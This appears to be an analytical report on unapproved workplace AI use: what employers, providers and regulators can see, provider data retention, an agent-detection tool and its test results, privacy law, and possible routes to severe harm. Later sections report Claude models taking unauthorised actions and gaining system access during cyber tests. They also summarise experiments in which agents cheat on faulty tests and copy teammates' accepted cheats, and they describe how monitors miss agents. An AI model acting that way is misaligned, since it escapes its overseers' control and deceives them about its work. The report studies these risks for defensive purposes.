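When an employee runs an agent on her own computer, her employer may not know, but the agent normally sends what it reads to a provider's model. The provider then has a record and may check it for misuse, so use that her employer doesn't know about is not necessarily unmonitored.

The table lists the main places where somebody could notice unapproved use. Canale and Soulis compare several of them from the employer's side.

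| Vantage point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company network | Which outside services company devices contact | Which program made the contact, much use away from the office, and models that run on the device |
| Browser | AI sites visited, extensions and, with DLP software, some pasted text | AI programs outside the browser |
| Endpoint | Tools installed, programs running and the services they contact | Personal devices, and agents that run entirely in the cloud |
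| Account permissions | OAuth grants to outside applications | Anything the worker pastes or uploads herself |
| Provider's logs | Prompts, uploaded files, answers and account details | Usually the worker's role, the sensitivity of the data and the employer's rules |
| Incident reports to regulators | Harm that somebody noticed and had a duty to report | Use that did no reportable harm, and harm that nobody noticed |

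An employer can combine the first four methods. If a laptop contacts Anthropic, a network log can't show whether an approved application or an unapproved script made the connection, but software on the laptop often can. An administrator can list the OAuth grants on the company's accounts to find permissions like the one that exposed Vercel. But many of these methods depend on a catalogue of known products. Microsoft's tool for finding cloud services in network logs recognises more than 31,000 applications, but it can't find any that are missing from its catalogue.

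### Who has the text and who knows the context

Suppose the planner at the water company pastes a list of pumping stations and their door codes into her personal chatbot and asks it to sort the list alphabetically. The provider has the whole conversation, but the request looks harmless. Her employer would recognise a serious leak if it could see the chat.

The provider can also be too suspicious. A bank's security engineer might ask a model how an attacker could exploit a flaw in the bank's login page. The provider may think he is preparing to commit a crime, while his manager knows that testing the page is his job.

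Providers have some clues about where people work. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists names, contact details, payment information and IP addresses among the data the company collects. If an employee registers with her work email address, OpenAI may tell her employer that the account exists, for example so that the employer can add it to a business plan. But a work address doesn't show what her job involves or whether her employer allows chatbots, and many people register with a personal one.

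### What providers look for

The same policy allows OpenAI to monitor anything users submit to its consumer services in order to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. OpenAI has said it uses automated systems and human reviewers, according to Gizmodo. In its work against hostile groups, OpenAI (2025) looks for patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

Google uses consumer Gemini chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with some help from human reviewers, even when a user has turned off the setting that keeps activity (Google, 2026). According to Notebookcheck, Google disconnects chats from the user's account before reviewers see them, so a reviewer who came across the list of door codes would not normally know who had submitted it.

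These checks are designed to catch people who misuse the service, not employees who break their employer's confidentiality rules. The provider may monitor the planner's chat for signs of a cyberattack but not for leaks.

Automated screening also makes the definition of unmonitored use hard to apply, because it depends on whether anyone able to act sees a record. If software checks a conversation and finds nothing, probably no person ever reads it. But software that can refuse a request can act without a person reading it. It seems better to say that providers use software to screen a great deal of use, but their staff read very little of it.

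A provider can look for patterns only as far back as it keeps conversations. The retention periods in the table below come from the companies' own pages, including OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and, for business accounts, Google (2026). In the table, "API" means the connection through which a customer's own software calls a model.

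| Provider | Personal account | Business use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | API monitoring logs: up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. Flagged chats: up to 2 years | API: up to 30 days. Flagged content: up to 2 years |
| Google | As the user chooses. Chats that a person has reviewed: up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them | Gemini app: up to 36 months, as the administrator chooses |

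All three companies make exceptions, such as keeping data for longer when the law requires it. Anthropic also keeps its safety systems' scores for flagged chats for up to seven years.

### When the provider keeps nothing

Some of OpenAI's business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI leaves their prompts and answers out of its monitoring logs, and the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. Automated checks still examine each request, but OpenAI has no stored conversation to compare with later ones.

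Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept conversations with its most capable models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors) for 30 days, even for customers that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage or extortion campaigns may be visible only across many requests. The change didn't affect personal accounts, because Anthropic was already keeping their conversations.

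Many customers in regulated industries found the rule difficult to accept, and OpenAI saw an opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI presented a system that would let businesses use its most advanced models without such retention. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software looks for patterns across related conversations, which stay in storage that the customer controls or has encrypted with its own keys. OpenAI learns the category and severity of a suspected problem but can't read the text unless the customer chooses to share it.

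In September Anthropic announced its own alternative, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The new system will store monitoring data in the customer's cloud account and send any flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, updated for the models released in November, still gives 30 days as the default retention period. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention for their own internal applications.

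So for now, when an employee at such a company uses the approved account, Anthropic may store none of her conversations. If a colleague breaks the rules and uses a personal account, Anthropic keeps his conversations at least until he deletes them. The employer may keep its own logs of the approved account, and Anthropic's real-time checks apply to both accounts. But Anthropic can more easily spot severe misuse that develops over several weeks if it happens on the unapproved account.

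Anthropic's new system could also combine the text and the context. If it flagged the engineer's questions about the login page, a reviewer at the bank could read them and ask him what he was working on. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some attempts at misuse involved stolen customer credentials. The bank's reviewer could check whether anyone at the bank had sent the requests.

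This works only for accounts that the customer administers. If the engineer had used a personal account, Anthropic would have had to judge his questions without knowing his job. This arrangement also depends on the customer's staff to follow up, since the system doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to review a flag.

Even a provider that keeps all its logs sees only the activity on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that hostile groups may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Ordinary employees also switch between chatbots, so no single provider can reconstruct a project from its logs.

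### Models that run without a provider

Use of an open-weight model is invisible to every provider only if the model runs on the worker's own machine. Many companies host such models on their servers and could log their use.

Local use reduces the employer's risk of a leak, because the planner's door codes stay on the machine unless she connects the model to tools that send them elsewhere. But it also removes the provider's safeguards, so nobody checks her prompts for misuse.

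An employer may still be able to detect a local model on a work laptop from the programs running on it, but probably nobody can detect one on an employee's home computer.

### Agents and their behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis built a program called Agent Detector to find agents on Windows computers, including homemade ones that no inventory lists. An obvious method would be to look for typical agent behavior, such as keeping a connection open to a remote server and running commands on the computer between messages.

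Much ordinary software does the same. A programmer's tools download packages and run installation scripts all day. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but differ in identity, for example because one contacts an AI service and the other a public index of software packages.

Let β(p) stand for everything observable about the behaviour of a program p, such as the commands it runs and the timing of its connections, but not the names of programs or services. If a is an agent and b is its twin, then β(a) = β(b). A detector f that uses only behaviour must therefore give the same answer for both:

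f(β(a)) = f(β(b))

Monitoring that doesn't show which service each program contacts will either miss an AI agent or raise a false alarm about a program that looks the same.

The argument is logically sound, but it doesn't show how common exact twins are on real computers. Real agents may also differ from other software in ways that a better rule could use, such as the timing of a model's answer as it arrives. Canale and Soulis accept this and say they tested only two simple rules.

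They compared Agent Detector with those two rules and with a list of known program names. The test included 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that weren't agents (such as a program that calls a model but has no tools) and nine harmless workloads. They ran everything five times on one laptop with ordinary user rights. The test used no working model. Most of the synthetic agents contacted a real AI service with an invalid key, got an error message and ran a harmless command anyway.

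| Method | Agents found, of 12 | AI components found, of 3 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, common scripting programs only | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins in the test and an ordinary software installation. On the laptop itself, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and a part of Windows. The list of names found nothing in the test because the synthetic agents had no product names, but it found real AI tools on the same machine.

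### How far the test can be trusted

Agent Detector's perfect score counts an agent as found if the program detected it in at least three of five runs. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three runs. In five more runs with administrator rights, which are closer to how a company would use the program, it found 11 of the 12. It found none of the agents in three extra cases designed around its known limits.

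Canale and Soulis also changed two of its rules after seeing its mistakes. They acknowledge that the five cases that revealed those mistakes are no longer a fair test. That leaves 16 of the 21 agents and harmless workloads.

Nine harmless workloads are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such workloads would still have a 63% chance of flagging none of the nine (0.95⁹). If it wrongly flagged 5% of a company's 950 laptops without agents, about 48 people would get a mistaken notice.

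In practice, Agent Detector would scan once an hour, whereas the test scanned within seconds of an agent's start. In a separate test, Canale and Soulis scanned at random moments for an agent that paused between requests, and 15 of 40 scans found it. If someone used such an agent for half an hour every working day, hourly scans would have about a 19% chance of finding it on a given day (0.5 × 0.375), but a 98% chance of finding it at least once in 20 days. The detector could therefore miss an agent on most days and still give an employer a decent monthly list of agents in use. The chances are lower with some AI services, because the detector can recognise connections to them only for the first few minutes.

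Even a perfect version of Agent Detector would miss the planner's chatbot, because the tool is designed to ignore connections from browsers. Its list of approved tools contains programs and services, not accounts, so an employee who signed in to an approved program with her personal account would presumably not trigger an alert.

### Monitoring and workers' privacy

Software that checks every employee's laptop once an hour is a form of surveillance, and staff who dislike it can move their AI use to their own devices. Canale and Soulis reply that their program records which tool someone uses but does not read prompts, conversations or file contents. It also shows the user what it finds. Microsoft's software for finding named agents on company computers does not notify users.

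Leaving out the content makes monitoring much less intrusive, but an employer may still learn something private from the name of a service, such as an AI tool for job applications or a chatbot for people with depression. Canale and Soulis also admit that hourly results add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent, so privacy depends heavily on how long the employer keeps the results and who can look them up.

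The line between content and other data isn't always clear either. Canale and Soulis cite research in which observers of encrypted traffic reconstructed 27% of an AI assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%, without access to the computer or the account. They think a tool for governing AI use should avoid such methods.

European law already requires some of these limits. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for the monitoring, must inform staff and may collect only the data it needs. Consent is rarely a suitable basis, because employees aren't usually free to refuse. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before introducing a way to monitor staff activity. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.

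This privacy means the employer learns less. It may find out that the planner runs an agent but not whether she has given it the door codes. Someone would have to ask her or read her files to learn that.

The privacy objection applies more strongly to approved accounts. OpenAI warns employees in *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* that an administrator may be able to read and export their prompts, files and conversation history. Access varies by plan. For example, OpenAI says the usage statistics in ChatGPT Business don't let administrators read everyone's chats. A company that takes control of its email domain may also gain access to accounts that employees opened themselves with a work address.

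Nobody seems to have measured how much AI use moves to private devices when an employer introduces monitoring that doesn't read content. Canale and Soulis expect blocking to cause such a move, but their own program could also cause it if people get annoyed by its notice, which reappears after every scan while an unapproved agent is on the computer. They suggest a trial in which the program runs without notices for a few weeks on some of a company's computers, after the employer has informed and consulted staff. This would show how common unapproved agents are, but not how people react to the notices.

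### What reaches regulators and outside evaluators

Regulators don't routinely receive the provider's conversations or the employer's logs. They mostly learn about AI at work when someone has to report harm. The table shows how the main reporting duties apply in the planner's case, assuming her company operates in the EU and her provider is also subject to Californian law.

| Duty | Who reports | What triggers a report | Would it cover the planner's chat? |
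|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The employer, within 72 hours of becoming aware | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Only if the text contained personal data and the employer found out |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Operators of important services, including water | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage | Possibly, if the employer learned that the door codes had leaked |
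| AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | The provider | A serious incident, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| California's law on frontier AI | The model's developer | A critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone | No |

The AI Act's reporting duty for deployers of high-risk systems applies from December 2027. It wouldn't cover her either, because sorting a list isn't a high-risk purpose.

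None of these duties depends on whether the employer approved the tool. In New South Wales, the privacy commissioner learned about the spreadsheet put into ChatGPT because it contained flood victims' personal data, not because the tool was unauthorised. Reports can therefore help count certain kinds of harm, but they give almost no indication of how much unapproved use there is.

A few duties arise from the content itself, even if no one has noticed any harm. US law requires OpenAI and other large providers to report apparent images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI keeps flagged images for human review even when a customer has zero data retention. The reporting duty would apply equally to an employee's personal account and an approved one.

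Providers also share some information voluntarily. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to share a user's data with the authorities if it decides the user has broken the law or its own terms. The company has published reports on misuse for more than two years, but these are case studies it selects, so nobody can use them to calculate how common misuse is.

Outside evaluators mostly examine models and providers' safeguards, not customers' workplaces. After Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, it planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reviewers with full access to a provider's logs could learn a lot about how a model behaved, but they couldn't tell which personal accounts employees had used against their employer's rules, because the provider doesn't have those rules.

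Privacy regulators could learn more from the breach reports they already receive if their forms asked whether an AI tool was involved, whether the organisation had approved it and who administered the account. The answers would show how many reported breaches began with unapproved AI, though not how many leaks employers never discovered.

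## Whether frontier-level risks can arrive through informal use

Frontier-level risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm that depends on the abilities of the most capable models. A burglar with the planner's list of door codes could do serious damage at a pumping station, but this falls outside the definition because he wouldn't need AI to do it. The term usually refers to three dangers: large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and capable agents that act against their users' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses such agents under misalignment and treats chemical weapons together with biological ones.

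Such harm could start in an office in several ways. Each is relevant to shadow AI mainly if the job lets a person do more than they could at home with the same account. If it doesn't, the danger may still be real, but an employer can do little about it.

### The same account at home

The most serious objection to the premise that hidden use at work could lead to severe harm is that anyone with a credit card can use a leading provider's best public model. AI capabilities therefore spread mainly because providers sell them to the public, and the office is only one of the places where people use them.

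The known cases of misuse give the objection some support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. In all but one case, the people responsible used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which are less capable than the company's top models, Fable and Mythos. The exception was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. So people who wanted to do harm mostly used models that were easy to get. But the public had Fable for only the last part of that period, and Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so nobody can tell from them how common misuse is.

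However, a job provides access, equipment and trust that an AI account doesn't. An engineer at a grid operator has confidential data about how the grid works and can log in to systems that outsiders can't reach. A laboratory technician has equipment and a plausible reason to order supplies. Both have colleagues who trust them and don't ask why they are working late.

This shows that jobs matter, but not yet that unapproved AI use does. The engineer could ask a chatbot her questions at home in the evening and use the answers at work the next morning, whatever her employer's rules. To support the premise, the lack of approval must also add to the risk.

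### An employee who wants to do harm

For an insider to cause frontier-level harm, four things have to be true:

1. An employee wants to cause severe harm, or someone bribes or threatens her into it.
2. A very capable model lets her do something she couldn't otherwise do.
3. Her job gives her access, data or equipment that the plan needs.
4. Nobody notices in time.

The second and third conditions often exclude each other, because employees with the most dangerous access tend to be experts, who need a model least. For example, a network administrator who can already shut down the network doesn't need instructions from AI to do it.

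Access and skill don't always go together, though. A billing clerk may have a log-in to the same network but not know how to get from there into more important systems. A capable agent might find a way for her. Improvements in models therefore probably add most to the danger posed by people with ordinary access and little technical skill, and every large employer has many such people.

Unapproved use by colleagues could also give such a person cover. Suppose 300 employees at a company upload files to personal chatbots, and one more does so to plan an attack. Security staff who see the uploads have 301 people to consider. If all but ten of the 300 stop because the company provides a good approved tool, security staff have 11 people to consider. This helps only if the attacker uses a company device, which a careful attacker would avoid, and if the approved tool doesn't serve the attacker's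 purpose just as well.

One of the Australian managers interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues worried that an employee could paste customer data into ChatGPT and then have it in their chat history, outside the company's control. That would be theft, but the employee could do the same with a private email account, so the harm wouldn't depend on the model.

### An agent that goes too far

An employee's agent could do severe damage without anyone intending it. The agent would have to take an action that its user wouldn't have allowed, on a system that many people depend on, before anyone could stop it.

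Safety tests in 2026 showed that capable models sometimes take such actions. The three incidents of unauthorised access that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during cybersecurity tests of Claude models. One model got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). The tests were meant to be isolated, but a mistake in an outside company's set-up had left the models connected to the internet. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

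In all these tests, the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of what an ordinary office account would do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This diagnosis is more relevant to offices, where an agent may also have a narrow task, such as producing the monthly accounts by noon.

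An agent can do much more harm at work than at home, where it can delete someone's photographs or spend their savings. A work agent may hold credentials for live systems, as in the cases where coding agents wiped company data. But most of those agents seem to have been approved, and each did its damage at a single company. Large-scale harm would require a user with access to something that thousands of organisations share, such as a cloud platform or a widely used software package. Few employees have that access, and their employers have strong reasons to restrict what any software can do with their credentials. An unapproved agent matters mainly because it runs with all of its user's access and so avoids those restrictions.

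Anthropic judges that several forms of misalignment are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use of its models than through its own internal use. This is plausible, because a developer's staff can run its newest models on the systems used to build and guard those models. But Anthropic is assessing its own products, and its judgment covers customer use in general, whether or not an employer approved it.

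### Cheating that spreads between agents

At work, an agent may also learn from other agents, for example when several employees' agents add code to the same repository. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether rule-breaking can spread this way. The agents had to solve programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

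When working alone, 7% of agents running one OpenAI model cheated. Others could read a file showing their teammates' earlier work and whether each piece had been accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents cheated without any example to follow, including 33% of those in teams whose file was still empty in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

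Catching cheats was not enough to stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one, which was almost always marked as rejected. A warning from an honest agent worked well when the cheat had no label, with 20% of agents cheating. When the file already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, and each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This gap may exaggerate the influence of neighbours, because an agent whose cheating spreads to a neighbour then counts as having a cheating neighbour itself.

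These are laboratory results, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Agents also didn't always keep cheating. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure fell to 39%, and in the large networks none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Results also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

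Cheating on a test is far less serious than attacking a power grid, but the experiments suggest that an employer who tests an agent alone may underestimate how much it will misbehave among other agents. If an employee connects an unapproved agent to a shared repository, nobody at the company has tested it, and it could copy bad behavior from colleagues' agents or spread its own to them. If the employee used the same agent at home, it would have no colleagues' work to copy.

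### An attacker who gets in through the tool

An attacker who breaks into an AI tool can use whatever permissions its users have granted it, as happened at Vercel. Nearly everything of value to the attacker there came from the access an employee had through her job. If she had connected the tool only to her private mailbox, the attacker would have got her private mail.

Unapproved use also increases the number of outside companies that an employer unknowingly depends on. Suppose employees have connected 40 different AI tools to their work accounts, and each tool's maker has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. The yearly chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, compared with 1% for a single approved tool. Most break-ins would have no important consequences, but the employer would have to deal with them without knowing which tools its staff had connected.

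The best argument against calling this a frontier-level risk is that the employee's tool only gives the attacker a way in, as happened at Vercel, and any AI used in the attack is the attacker's own.

Two things could still make the harm both large and dependent on AI. First, a popular tool holds permissions from workers at many companies, so stealing those permissions once could give an attacker access to all of them. Second, capable agents could let a small group of attackers exploit hundreds of the openings created by shadow AI at once, instead of choosing a few. An attacker might also want the employee's AI account itself, if it gives access to a model he can't get elsewhere, which depends on how providers restrict their models.

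### The same wrong answer in many essential services

Harm could also build up without an attacker or an agent. If staff at many water, power and phone companies rely on the same faulty answers from a chatbot, several services could fail together. The main evidence on informal use at such companies comes from interviews with Australian managers by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, the country's national science agency. The interviews covered ten operators in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications.

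Interviewees at all but one of these operators reported unapproved use of AI chat tools. One estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used them this way, and another admitted using one to prepare a technical report. Interviewees described people chatting with a model and deciding for themselves what to do with the answer. None knew of an unapproved agent or of AI in a safety-critical system.

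Most of the incidents the interviewees described were minor. Staff had put engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions into public chatbots. At one operator, someone breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information. Another interviewee called the incidents "real benign stuff". Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues think some managers judged harm too narrowly, by whether customers' data had leaked, when details of how a network operates could be more useful to an enemy.

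Several interviewees doubted that staff check what chatbots tell them. One said that people accept an answer because "that's what Copilot or ChatGPT said". The study reports no case in which a wrong answer disrupted a service.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues think informal AI use causes what they call "assurance erosion". Regulators expect an operator to know which systems it runs, see what they do and be able to show afterwards who was responsible for a decision. Informal use gradually makes this harder, even if nothing goes wrong. An operator may then appear to comply with the rules but lack the evidence to prove it. Managers also get used to the small breaches because they do no visible harm.

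Suppose a pump fails because an engineer set too long an interval between inspections. He took the figure from a chatbot on his personal account and has since deleted the conversation. Investigators can see the interval in the maintenance plan but can't find out where it came from or which other plans contain the same mistake. With logs from an approved tool, they could search for both.

The idea is useful, but the interviews don't show that assurance has eroded. They took place over a few months, with no earlier measurement for comparison, and the researchers inferred some of the risks from gaps in the operators' controls. Only one of the 32 interviewees had a job classed as security and risk, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on senior leaders may under-represent front-line practices. So the absence of reported agents and serious incidents is only modestly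 reassuring, and the estimate of 80 or 90% is a manager's guess.

Shared errors are worse than independent ones because they make several services fail together. Suppose 20 water companies each need to know how often to inspect a type of valve, and each has a 5% chance of getting a dangerously wrong answer. On average, one company gets a wrong answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least ten get one is about one in 88 million. If they all ask the same model and get the same answer, the chance is 5%.

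Checking the answers can restore most of the protection, if people do it well. If engineers at each company independently catch 90% of wrong answers, the chance that at least ten companies act on the mistake falls to about one in 2.8 million. If they catch only half, the chance is about 3%. Real errors would be less uniform, since people word their questions differently and a model can answer the same question in different ways.

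The job matters here, because a wrong answer about valves does little harm at home. It is less clear what the lack of approval adds. Approved tools also make mistakes, and they may make shared errors more likely. Most of the Australian operators that offered an approved tool had chosen Microsoft Copilot, while their staff informally used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others. Unapproved use may therefore bring a wider variety of tools, but it leaves fewer records for tracing errors.

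This kind of failure could be severe, but it doesn't fit the definition of frontier-level risk well, because even a mediocre model can give bad advice about valves. The best models' abilities affect this risk indirectly. As answers become more reliable, people have less reason to check them, so the rare mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed.

### When access to the model comes with the job

Some of the most dangerous abilities are no longer equally available to employees at home and at work. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, is available to everyone, while organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

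The difference between Fable and Mythos hardly matters for most office work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific tasks. The gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene, and those interventions could matter a great deal to someone planning a cyberattack. The objection that the same help is generally available is therefore much weaker for the abilities those safeguards restrict. An employee of an approved organisation can do things at work that she can't do with a public account at home, because her job now supplies the model as well as the access.

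The number of people this concerns depends on the approval rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, each of which relaxes the safeguards to a different degree.

| Level | Work it is for | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | Up to 75 |
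| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Organisations that want either of the two higher levels must confirm that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, are forbidden at every level.

These rules make a serious insider threat less likely, but they leave gaps that resemble shadow AI. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, so if the security officer of a 40-person company obtains it, the receptionist gets it too. An employee might also use an approved account for a private project, or lend it to a colleague who was refused one. In both cases the organisation has approved the tool but not that use of it, so a search for unapproved tools would not detect it.

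An independent researcher can get Defense Access at home, even without a job, by proving their identity and describing their security work. At that level, an employer mostly decides who else shares the access.

### The contractor and the restricted model

In April 2026, members of a private Discord group that collects information about unreleased models used Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had given the model, the first of its Mythos models, only to selected organisations. The group got in partly through the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They guessed where to find the model from what they knew of Anthropic's past practices, which had been exposed in an earlier theft of data from the AI training company Mercor, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users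 leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*.

All these details come from Bloomberg, which relied on a person familiar with the matter but also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), adds little independent confirmation because it cites Reuters. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the activity had gone further. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome.

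The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, so the case shows how access can spread beyond authorised users, but not that severe harm follows. It is still the clearest example of a job providing access that an ordinary account could not. It did not depend on an employer overlooking chatbot use. The contractor's employee had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems, and the group used that access for a purpose nobody had authorised.

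David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His reasoning is sound if each of them poses even a tiny risk. If 3,000 people had access and each had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the group got in.

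On the same assumption, a limit of 25 users reduces one organisation's chance of a leak to about 2.5%. But 100 such organisations would have 2,500 users, and the chance of at least one leak would be about 92%. Limits on each organisation therefore protect the model much less as the number of organisations grows. That number has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that about 150 organisations would join the roughly 50 that had access to Mythos Preview. Most of the new organisations provide critical infrastructure, and each had to meet security requirements before joining.

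These organisations are the same kind as the Australian operators whose staff often used chatbots without approval. The interviews ended in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they don't show how well such organisations control a restricted model. An operator might control use of that model far more carefully than use of ChatGPT, since it has to apply for access and can lose it.

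The staff of approved organisations matter most while nobody else has comparable abilities, and that period may be short. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the restriction as a way to give defenders time to fix weaknesses before similar models become generally available. The limits on public models also change. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless, but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. Once the public can get an ability without special approval, a job at an approved organisation no longer gives staff special access to the model, though it still gives them the same systems, data, equipment and trust as before.
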